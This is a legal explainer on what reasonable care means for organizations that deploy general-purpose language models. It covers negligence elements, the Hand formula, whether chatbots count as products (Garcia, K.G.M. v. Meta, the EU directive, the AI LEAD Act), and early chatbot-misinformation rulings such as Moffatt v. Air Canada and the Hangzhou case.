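# What Counts as Reasonable Care for Deployers of General-Purpose Language Models

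## What is reasonable care, and who is a deployer?

A general-purpose language model is trained to produce text for an open-ended range of tasks. The same model can answer a bank's customers, summarize a patient's records and draft a legal brief. The organization that trains the model and makes it available is the developer. An organization that uses it, in a service or in its own work, is a deployer, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both. When bad advice from such a system harms someone, the most widely available route to compensation is a negligence claim. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care toward someone to whom the defendant owed it.

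Negligence is part of tort law, which governs when one party must compensate another for a wrong, whether or not they had a contract. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each American state has its own version. It applies to new technologies without a new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The defendant is always a person or an organization, not the chatbot. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal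 statement on liability* reports that the Taskforce, an expert group of judges and lawyers, starts its draft statement on AI harms from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law.

### The four elements

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can take a common painkiller with the blood thinner her doctor prescribed, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that the combination is safe. She takes both and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that each of four things is more likely than not to be true.

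The first is duty, a legal obligation on the pharmacy to take reasonable care toward people like her. A business that invites customers to ask it questions will seldom succeed in denying this duty, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes duty as a non-issue in most negligence cases. Duty is seriously disputed when the injured person is more distant, such as a neighbor to whom the customer passed on the advice. American courts disagree on how to handle such cases. Steenson (2023) finds that some states consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding if a duty exists, while others have stopped considering it at that stage. The difference matters because judges decide duty, often early in a case, and juries usually decide the rest.

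Most of the argument in an AI case is likely to be about the next element, breach. Because a wrong answer is not itself a breach, the customer has to point to something the pharmacy did or failed to do, such as launching the chatbot without testing it on questions about drug interactions, or not referring those questions to a pharmacist.

Causation has two parts. The customer must show that she would not have been injured without the pharmacy's failure, so she loses if she would have taken the pills anyway, or if better testing would not have caught the error. The link between the failure and the injury must also be close enough that it is fair to hold the pharmacy responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. A bizarre chain of later events can break that link.

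Finally, there must be damage of a kind the law recognizes, such as internal bleeding. Carelessness that hurts nobody gives no one a claim. If the chatbot had only cost the customer money, by misquoting a price, many courts would dismiss the negligence claim and leave her to contract law. Courts are similarly wary of claims for emotional distress without physical injury. These limits leave a large gap for conversational software. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent built on a model defrauds a consumer because the developer was careless, but under existing negligence doctrine the developer owed the consumer no duty to guard against that loss.

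### How a court judges breach

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person, someone of ordinary prudence, would take in the defendant's position. The standard is objective. Choi notes that the law judges all drivers alike, whether they are professional racers or newly licensed, and that an AI modeler could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy that deploys a language model could hardly excuse itself by saying it had never heard of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Doing what every other pharmacy does would not be enough either if the whole trade is lax. But nobody has to adopt research techniques that are not yet established in practice.

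The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its current text on negligence, reproduced in H2O's open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors for judging reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of preventing or reducing the risk.

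Judge Learned Hand had put those factors into algebra decades earlier, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but no one knew it was leaking, because the attendant who should have been aboard had left 21 hours before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also careless and should bear part of the loss.

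Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party that omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, discounted by the chance of that harm. (Where a precaution only lowers the risk, the P that counts is the part it removes.) The court put no figures into the formula, and its holding was narrow. In a crowded wartime harbor, it was fair to require someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. Hand left the question of nights open, and remarked that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. Trial judges today usually instruct juries in terms of the reasonable person and leave out the algebra, but the comparison underneath is much the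 same.

Perry (2024) reports that most scholars understand the formula as a way to encourage efficient conduct, so that people spend on safety as long as the spending saves more than it costs. Perry also identifies a weakness that matters for chatbots, which is that courts have been very reluctant to count the harm a precaution itself does to third parties. If the pharmacy programmed its chatbot to refuse every question about medicines, it would avoid the wrong answer in the example, but another customer would miss a correct warning.

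Negligence differs from strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A pharmacy that had tested its chatbot for a year would still have to compensate the customer. The classic cases are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts hesitate to add to the list. Some campaigners want legislatures to add to it instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, on the ground that the public cannot trust those companies to take reasonable care. Product liability, which holds sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, has some strict rules and some that closely resemble negligence.

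### Four kinds of deployer

What counts as a reasonable precaution depends on what the defendant could have known and done, and "deployer" covers organizations in very different positions.

| Deployer | Example | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory running its own chatbot | OpenAI with ChatGPT | How it trained and tested the model; patterns of use and complaints across all users | The model, its safeguards, who may use it, and whether to withdraw it |
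| A business building on another firm's model | The pharmacy | Its own instructions to the model, its source documents and its customers' conversations; little of the training or the vendor's internal tests | What the service is for, testing before launch, and when a human takes over |
| A professional using a model in client work | A lawyer drafting a brief | The request, the output and the client's file; almost nothing of how the model arrived at the output | Whether to rely on each output before it affects anyone |
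| An employer using a model internally | An insurer whose staff summarize claims | Use of the tools it has licensed and logs; often not the tools that staff use on their own | Permitted uses, access to data, staff training, and which decisions need review |

*Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a practitioner's survey of the early lawsuits, lists duties that plaintiffs may allege against one party or another, including testing for the specific use, training downstream users, choosing a tool suited to the task and avoiding blind reliance on outputs. Courts will decide which of these duties exist, partly based on how much control the defendant had. The burden of taking precautions, B in Hand's formula, differs from row to row. A laboratory can correct a recurring error once for millions of users, while a lawyer can't correct the model but can look up a cited case in a few minutes. The business in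 the second row is in the most awkward position, since it chooses the setting in which customers rely on the answers but cannot inspect the model that produces them. An employer also shares liability for careless acts that its employees commit in the course of their work.

The categories overlap. A hospital may offer patients a chatbot while its doctors consult a model about treatment and its billing office uses a third tool.

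### Why general-purpose models strain the test

The first difficulty is that a general-purpose model will attempt almost anything its users ask, whereas a narrow model, as Ramakrishnan points out, might steer a car or diagnose a disease but not both. The pharmacy may have meant its chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and refills, but customers will also ask it about overdoses and chest pain, and the pharmacy cannot list everything that could go wrong.

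Outputs also vary. The same question can get a correct answer once and a false one the next time, so a single passed test proves little, and an injured customer may be unable to reproduce the answer that hurt her. The vendor may also update the model after launch, in which case customers may no longer be using the version the pharmacy tested. Och warns that updates and retraining can make it hard to establish which version caused an injury. Dated records of versions and conversations therefore help both sides.

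Foreseeability is the deepest problem. A deployer knows that its model will sometimes be wrong but cannot predict which answers will be wrong. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argued that this could regularly cause injured people's negligence claims to fail. He was writing about decision-assistance tools, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor, and started from the premise that no theory of negligence holds people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care. If users cannot tell a tool's errors from its successes, each error is a "statistical certainty" built into the technology rather than the user's fault. Selbst doubted that courts would simply adapt as they gained experience, because companies are secretive and AI changes quickly.

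A good reply in many language-model cases is that the law does not require a defendant to foresee the precise injury. According to Choi, the manner of injury is unimportant if the defendant should have foreseen harm of that general nature, and hallucination is by now a very familiar risk. The pharmacy could not have predicted this answer to this customer, but it could have predicted that some fraction of medication answers would be false and acted on that. P then applies to the whole deployment instead of the single answer. Selbst's argument is also strongest for tools that find patterns no human can recognize, whereas a person can look up a drug interaction or a court citation.

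The objection holds only as a point about human attention, since a person who could check any one output may be unable to check hundreds a day. Courts can also disagree about whether a harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that judges sometimes declare a harm unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair to them.

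### Judging the people or judging the technology

These difficulties have divided scholars over what a court should examine. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks it should examine the people who build and manage AI systems. He argues that much AI policy is based on technical features, such as the computing power used in training, and that product liability likewise focuses on the product and plays down the human decisions behind it. In his view, this lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause others. Under negligence law, a court would consider how carefully they designed, tested, released and maintained the system, and the same law would apply equally to those who carelessly use a model someone else trained. Choi dismisses the defense that the model acted unpredictably, arguing that a company is still responsible for releasing a volatile system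 without proper controls.

Choi's longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), explains how courts could assess fault in practice. Building a model involves identifiable choices about learning methods, data and tests, which a court can examine even if nobody can explain a particular output. But the article supports fault less firmly than his slogan "fault should be the default" suggests. For now, it favors strict liability, by analogy with early aviation, when lawmakers made operators pay for crashes because flying was dangerous and not yet essential. As AI became part of ordinary life, courts would move away from strict liability. They would apply ordinary reasonable care to work on which experts can agree on baseline standards. Where work calls for discretionary judgment and experts still disagree, they would apply the professional standard, which defers to customary practice in the field.

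Catherine Sharkey, also a law professor, argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should concentrate on defects in the product because developers' practices are often opaque. She draws on pharmaceuticals, where many risks appear only after release and the threat of lawsuits pushes manufacturers to keep looking for them. Choi responds that liability without fault produces useful information only if developers know, or can find out, how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost; otherwise, it merely penalizes them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that if every failure of a safety filter counted as a malfunction, the law would penalize companies for installing filters. He would compare the system's performance with what properly warned consumers expect.

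The dispute is largely about proof, and Sharkey has the stronger point here. An injured customer knows what the chatbot told her but nothing about the meetings that preceded its launch. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, accepts that the cost of finding such evidence can lower settlements and discourage suits. He would borrow from product liability and let a plaintiff reach the jury on the model's behavior alone when that behavior is closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Liability would still rest on carelessness, and the model's behavior would be evidence of it.

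No authoritative text has settled the matter. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, whose two reporters (lead drafters) are Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, covers only bodily injury and property damage and was still in draft in June 2026. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different liability rules for different AI harms.

Most of this debate is about developers, and it matters less for some deployers. A doctor or an employer who uses a model does not sell it to anyone, so a claim against them will normally rest on negligence whichever side wins. Selbst thinks this is right, because otherwise a professional could escape a duty of care by "buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay. The position of the laboratory and the business with a public chatbot is less certain, because a court might treat the application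 they offer as a product.

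## Is a language-model application a product, and does that change the standard?

Until the mid-twentieth century, an American hurt by a factory-made product had two main routes to compensation. *The platform is the product*, an article on SCOCAblog, which covers California's Supreme Court, explains why both often failed. Warranty law usually protected only people who had bought directly from the manufacturer. A negligence claim required the injured person to identify the careless step in a production process she had never seen. Justice Roger Traynor argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) that the manufacturer should pay even when it had not been negligent, because it could guard against hazards the public could not, and could insure against the rest as a cost of doing business. His view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), and most other states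 followed.

A product can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's plan, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the plan itself is flawed, which means every unit has the flaw. It is also defective if the maker fails to warn users of a danger. Claims about chatbots will mostly concern design and warnings, since customers normally get the software the company meant to ship.

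### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The customer whose pharmacy's chatbot approved a dangerous combination of drugs would say that nobody expects this of a pharmacy, and she would not have to propose a better chatbot. The pharmacy would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that a notice beside the chat window said so. The result is hard to predict because people's expectations of a new technology are unsettled.

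The risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account the cost and feasibility of a safer design. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and without which the product was not reasonably safe. The customer might propose that the chatbot check every pair of drugs against a database of interactions, or pass questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist. She would probably need an expert to show that the change would have caught her question without making the service much worse for everyone else.

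### How close this comes to negligence

Suppose the chatbot answers 500,000 medication questions a year and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. If one in ten of those 50 dangerous answers leads to an injury, at an average loss of $100,000, the yearly harm is $500,000. Suppose also that passing questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist would prevent $400,000 of that harm and cost $200,000 in salaries and customers' waiting time.

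Under Learned Hand's formula, the pharmacy was careless to omit this precaution because the cost of taking it (B) is $200,000 and the expected harm without it (P × L) is $400,000. Under the risk-utility test, the same arithmetic makes the chatbot defective, because an alternative design would have saved more than it cost. Since the Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, the plaintiff cannot use this test to hold the pharmacy liable for a danger that nobody could have anticipated. Failure-to-warn claims are even closer to negligence, as they usually depend on whether a reasonable company would have warned of a risk it knew or should have known about.

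The plaintiff has to prove different things in each claim, though. In negligence she must show that the pharmacy failed to take reasonable care at some point, whereas in a design claim she compares the chatbot with a better one and can win without learning who made which decisions. In California, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Where she must prove an alternative design herself, the product claim can be harder than the negligence claim, because her expert has to do engineering that the company never did.

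In a negligence case, the pharmacy would defend itself with its test reports, audits and training records. In strict liability, this evidence of due care is irrelevant in principle, though courts admit some of it. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), California's Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to use evidence of industry practice that bore on the balance of risks and benefits, but not to show that it had acted reasonably. By that logic, a test showing that a filter blocked thousands of harmless questions would be admissible, while a certificate in AI governance probably would not.

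### What the *Garcia* court held

All of this assumes that a language-model application is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and adds that other things qualify when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, raises the question of whether a chatbot qualifies. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for conversations with invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case at the outset, so in ruling she had to take the complaint's factual allegations as true.

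The defendants argued that the app was a service. Judge Conway noted that courts generally do not classify ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She drew on a Florida trial court's decision in *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a man struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. That court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from the information it carried.

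Garcia's complaint objected both to the app's content, including sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide, and to its design. It alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material. Judge Conway held that Character A.I. was a product for the product liability claims so far as they "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

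The holding therefore covers part of one group of claims. The negligence claim did not depend on it and went forward on a separate ruling about duty. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge knew of no authority requiring her to plead a history of heeding warnings. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective and applied neither design test. According to swspeech.pages.dev, an anonymous legal website, the parties later settled on confidential terms, so the case ended before a ruling on the merits.

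Lawyers have described the ruling differently. The title of Morrison Foerster's note, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, suggests a general rule about software. Garcia's own lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), called the core issue whether the language model behind the app is a defective product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* accurately limits the holding to defects in the app's design. The reading by Garcia's lawyers has some support in another part of the order, where Judge Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component. The claim rested on allegations that Google contributed technology to the model and took a substantial part in integrating it into the app. The order only entitled Garcia to try to prove that claim.

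The line between design and content is also thinner than it looks. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a good lawyer could say the same of almost any harmful output. The pharmacy's customer would lose if she attacked the false sentence itself, but she could recast her claim as one about a chatbot with no check on drug interactions. (A court in Hangzhou, China, has treated generated text as a service.)

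### A verdict without a product

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 held two technology companies liable for the design of their software, although the judge had already dismissed the product liability claims. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube. According to SCOCAblog, the court ruled that social media platforms are services rather than products because they are intangible. It also thought the two tests for defective design were unworkable for something that everyone uses differently, and preferred negligence because it is more flexible.

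The case against Meta went to the jury on negligence alone. The *Verdict Form* for Meta (Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles, 2026) has seven questions. The first two are whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The other five concern warnings, including whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given one. The jurors answered yes to all seven. A jury hearing product claims would have considered much of the same evidence, but it would have compared Instagram with a safer version of Instagram rather than Meta with a reasonable company.

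Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) puts the damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. Half of the total was punitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*. The same article explains that the plaintiff's lawyers, by focusing on design features, overcame pretrial defenses based on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. So the division between design and content that decided the product question in *Garcia* also matters in negligence cases. At trial the companies blamed the plaintiff's family relationships and disabilities for her condition, but the jury rejected that argument.

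The verdict is from one trial court and concerns social media, not language models. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP expects appeals. Other judges have taken a different view of whether software can be a product. A federal court handling similar cases declined to classify whole platforms but held that particular functions could be products. In *Neville v. Snap*, parents blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of children who bought fentanyl from other users. A California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue.

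### The European directive

American judges still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not treat information as a product, which leaves unresolved how to handle false statements in a model's output. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

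The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules cover products that companies first supply or bring into use after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially updated system counts as a new product from the date of the update, so many existing chatbots may come under the new rules. National parliaments must first write the rules into their own law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve more countries had drafts. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person can't ordinarily enforce the directive directly against a private company.

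Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more than people actually expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and misuse, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to learn after release. A company cannot make a defective product safe by listing every possible side effect, so the notice beside the pharmacy's chat window would protect the pharmacy less than it would in the United States. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

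The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. She also benefits from several rebuttable presumptions, which the court must accept unless the defendant proves otherwise.

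| If this is the case | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

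The last row seems to fit language models especially well. The preamble lists machine learning among the sources of technical complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive.

Manufacturers can still use a form of foreseeability as a defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. Member states may withdraw this defense for some types of product. It would seldom help with hallucinations, which are well known in the field. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not when the cause is software or an update within its control.

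The directive covers a narrower range of losses. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Businesses cannot claim under it, and no one can recover for purely financial loss. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, applies this to agents, which are models that take actions through software with little or no step-by-step approval. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

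### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

The brand rule probably matters more for deployers. Anyone who presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product is legally treated as the manufacturer. A pharmacy that supplies customers with a chatbot under its own name is therefore at serious risk of counting as the manufacturer, even though another firm trained the model. A doctor who consults a model privately doesn't supply it to anyone, so the ordinary national rules on fault still apply.

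The other route is substantial modification, which applies when someone changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A retailer that instructs a general-purpose model to answer delivery questions would hardly meet either condition. A company that retrains the model to recommend drug doses, a use its vendor had not assessed, could well meet both. If so, the company would be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the damage came from a part of the system its changes did not affect.

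Neither route helps someone who lost only money or whose doctor relied on a bad answer. A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but the European Commission, which proposed it in 2022, withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new version in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. That act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

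### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. In August 2026, the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as only introduced.

The bill would give a claimant four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise, and a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The drafting shows how much negligence and product law now overlap. A claim for careless design requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The text of the fourth ground has no such requirement and makes the developer liable even if it "exercised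 all possible care". A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore prefer the fourth ground, and courts would have to decide what role remained for the first.

Deployers would be better off under the bill than in Europe. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and a use the developer intended would count as neither. If the developer was a party to the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. The bill also covers financial loss and some emotional distress, which the European directive leaves out or restricts. It would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* identifies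 as a possible problem of due process and fairness.

More recently, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would expose both operators and developers to civil and criminal liability, according to Graham (2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

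### Should software count as a product?

Supporters of the product label mostly repeat Traynor's reasons. A software company ships the same code to millions of strangers who cannot inspect it, and it is better able than they are to prevent injuries or insure against them. SCOCAblog argues that a platform can be a product even though everybody uses it differently, just as a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The comparison works for autoplay and notifications, which behave alike for everyone, but less well for a language model, whose output varies and is what may injure someone. The same article argues more persuasively that a medical AI app is a product because it replaces a professional's individual judgment with a mass-distributed system.

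The case against treating these applications as products is partly that product law does not fit them, as in *K.G.M.*, and partly that liability would cost too much. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the Florida ruling, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That seems overstated as an objection to the product label. A plaintiff who must prove a reasonable alternative design does not win merely because a model was wrong, and a company that escapes product law still faces juries on negligence. Because negligence claims remain, SCOCAblog is wrong that social media companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive without strict liability, as *K.G.M.* led to punitive damages without it.

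Traynor's reasons also fit a developer better than the pharmacy, which controls much less of the system. The Senate bill deals with this by letting the court dismiss a deployer that used the system as intended, provided the developer can pay. If both companies are liable, the European directive lets the injured person recover in full from either one and leaves the companies to divide the cost.

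## What care do courts require when a chatbot gives false information?

Judges have rarely had to decide whether a company took reasonable care over its chatbot's answers. The three decisions that address the question most directly come from a small-claims tribunal in Canada, an internet court in China and a trial court in Georgia. Only the Canadian claimant won. None of the claimants had suffered a physical injury, and the other two could not show any financial loss.

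### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to Air Canada's bereavement page, but the policy there did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, but the airline refused the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

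In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. This type of claim lets people recover money they lost by relying on a careless statement, although courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer.

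Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his interpretation of the airline's argument, though it has become the best-known part of the case. He answered that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that Air Canada is responsible for everything there.

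After finding that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's own, Rivers spent one paragraph on whether the airline had been careless. Air Canada argued that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He did not name a precaution that Air Canada should have taken, and he could hardly have done so, because the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. Sookman, who writes on Canadian internet law, calls this lack of information unfortunate and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the system.

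Such evidence probably would not have saved the airline from liability. Air Canada already had the right answer on its site, and an employee could have compared it with the chatbot's answer in minutes. In Learned Hand's terms, the burden of the precaution was close to zero, so even a loss of a few hundred dollars per customer would justify it. The law firm Pinsent Masons understands the tribunal to have thought that Air Canada was better placed than a customer to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

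Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Missing evidence also contributed to that outcome. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the estimate of $380 each way that Moffatt had received by telephone.

The decision has very little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision and that no court has to follow it. According to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal operates online and hears claims of up to $5,000. It may accept evidence that a court would exclude, and here it held no oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The chatbot also may not have used a language model. The conversation took place 19 days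 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that the system matched keywords to scripted replies. Sookman later added a note that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI. The case is good evidence that a company will have to answer for its chatbot's statements, but weak evidence of how much care a language model requires.

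### The university campus in Hangzhou

The defendant in Hangzhou ran a general-purpose chat application on a language model it had developed. On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked about applying to a university, and the application described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, the application repeated the claim and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information proved wrong. Liang then pasted in the university's own admissions information, and the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, sets out the court's reasoning.

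The Hangzhou court held that the offer of compensation was not binding on anyone, because an AI system is not a legal person, the company had not used the application to convey such a promise, and no user could reasonably rely on a randomly generated one. Rivers had also refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but he concluded that its words were therefore Air Canada's.

The court then applied the general fault rule in China's Civil Code rather than strict product liability. It reasoned that a general-purpose service has no specific use against which anyone could inspect its quality, that its text is not normally very dangerous in itself, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates. It also thought that strict liability could hold back a developing industry. Liang claimed only financial harm, from a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking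 the facts and pursuing the claim. The court said that such a loss does not by itself show that anyone acted unlawfully, so the case depended on whether the company had breached a duty of care.

The court set the strictness of that duty by the type of failure. For content that Chinese law prohibits, the provider has a strict duty of review. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the same newspaper, describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as the prohibited text appears. For accuracy, the provider has a duty to make suitable efforts, which the court understood as using the technical measures common in the industry. Between these two is a duty to warn, under which the provider must tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong and warn them immediately when important interests are at stake.

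The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the company had also completed the security filings and assessments the state requires and showed that it had several layers of safeguards.

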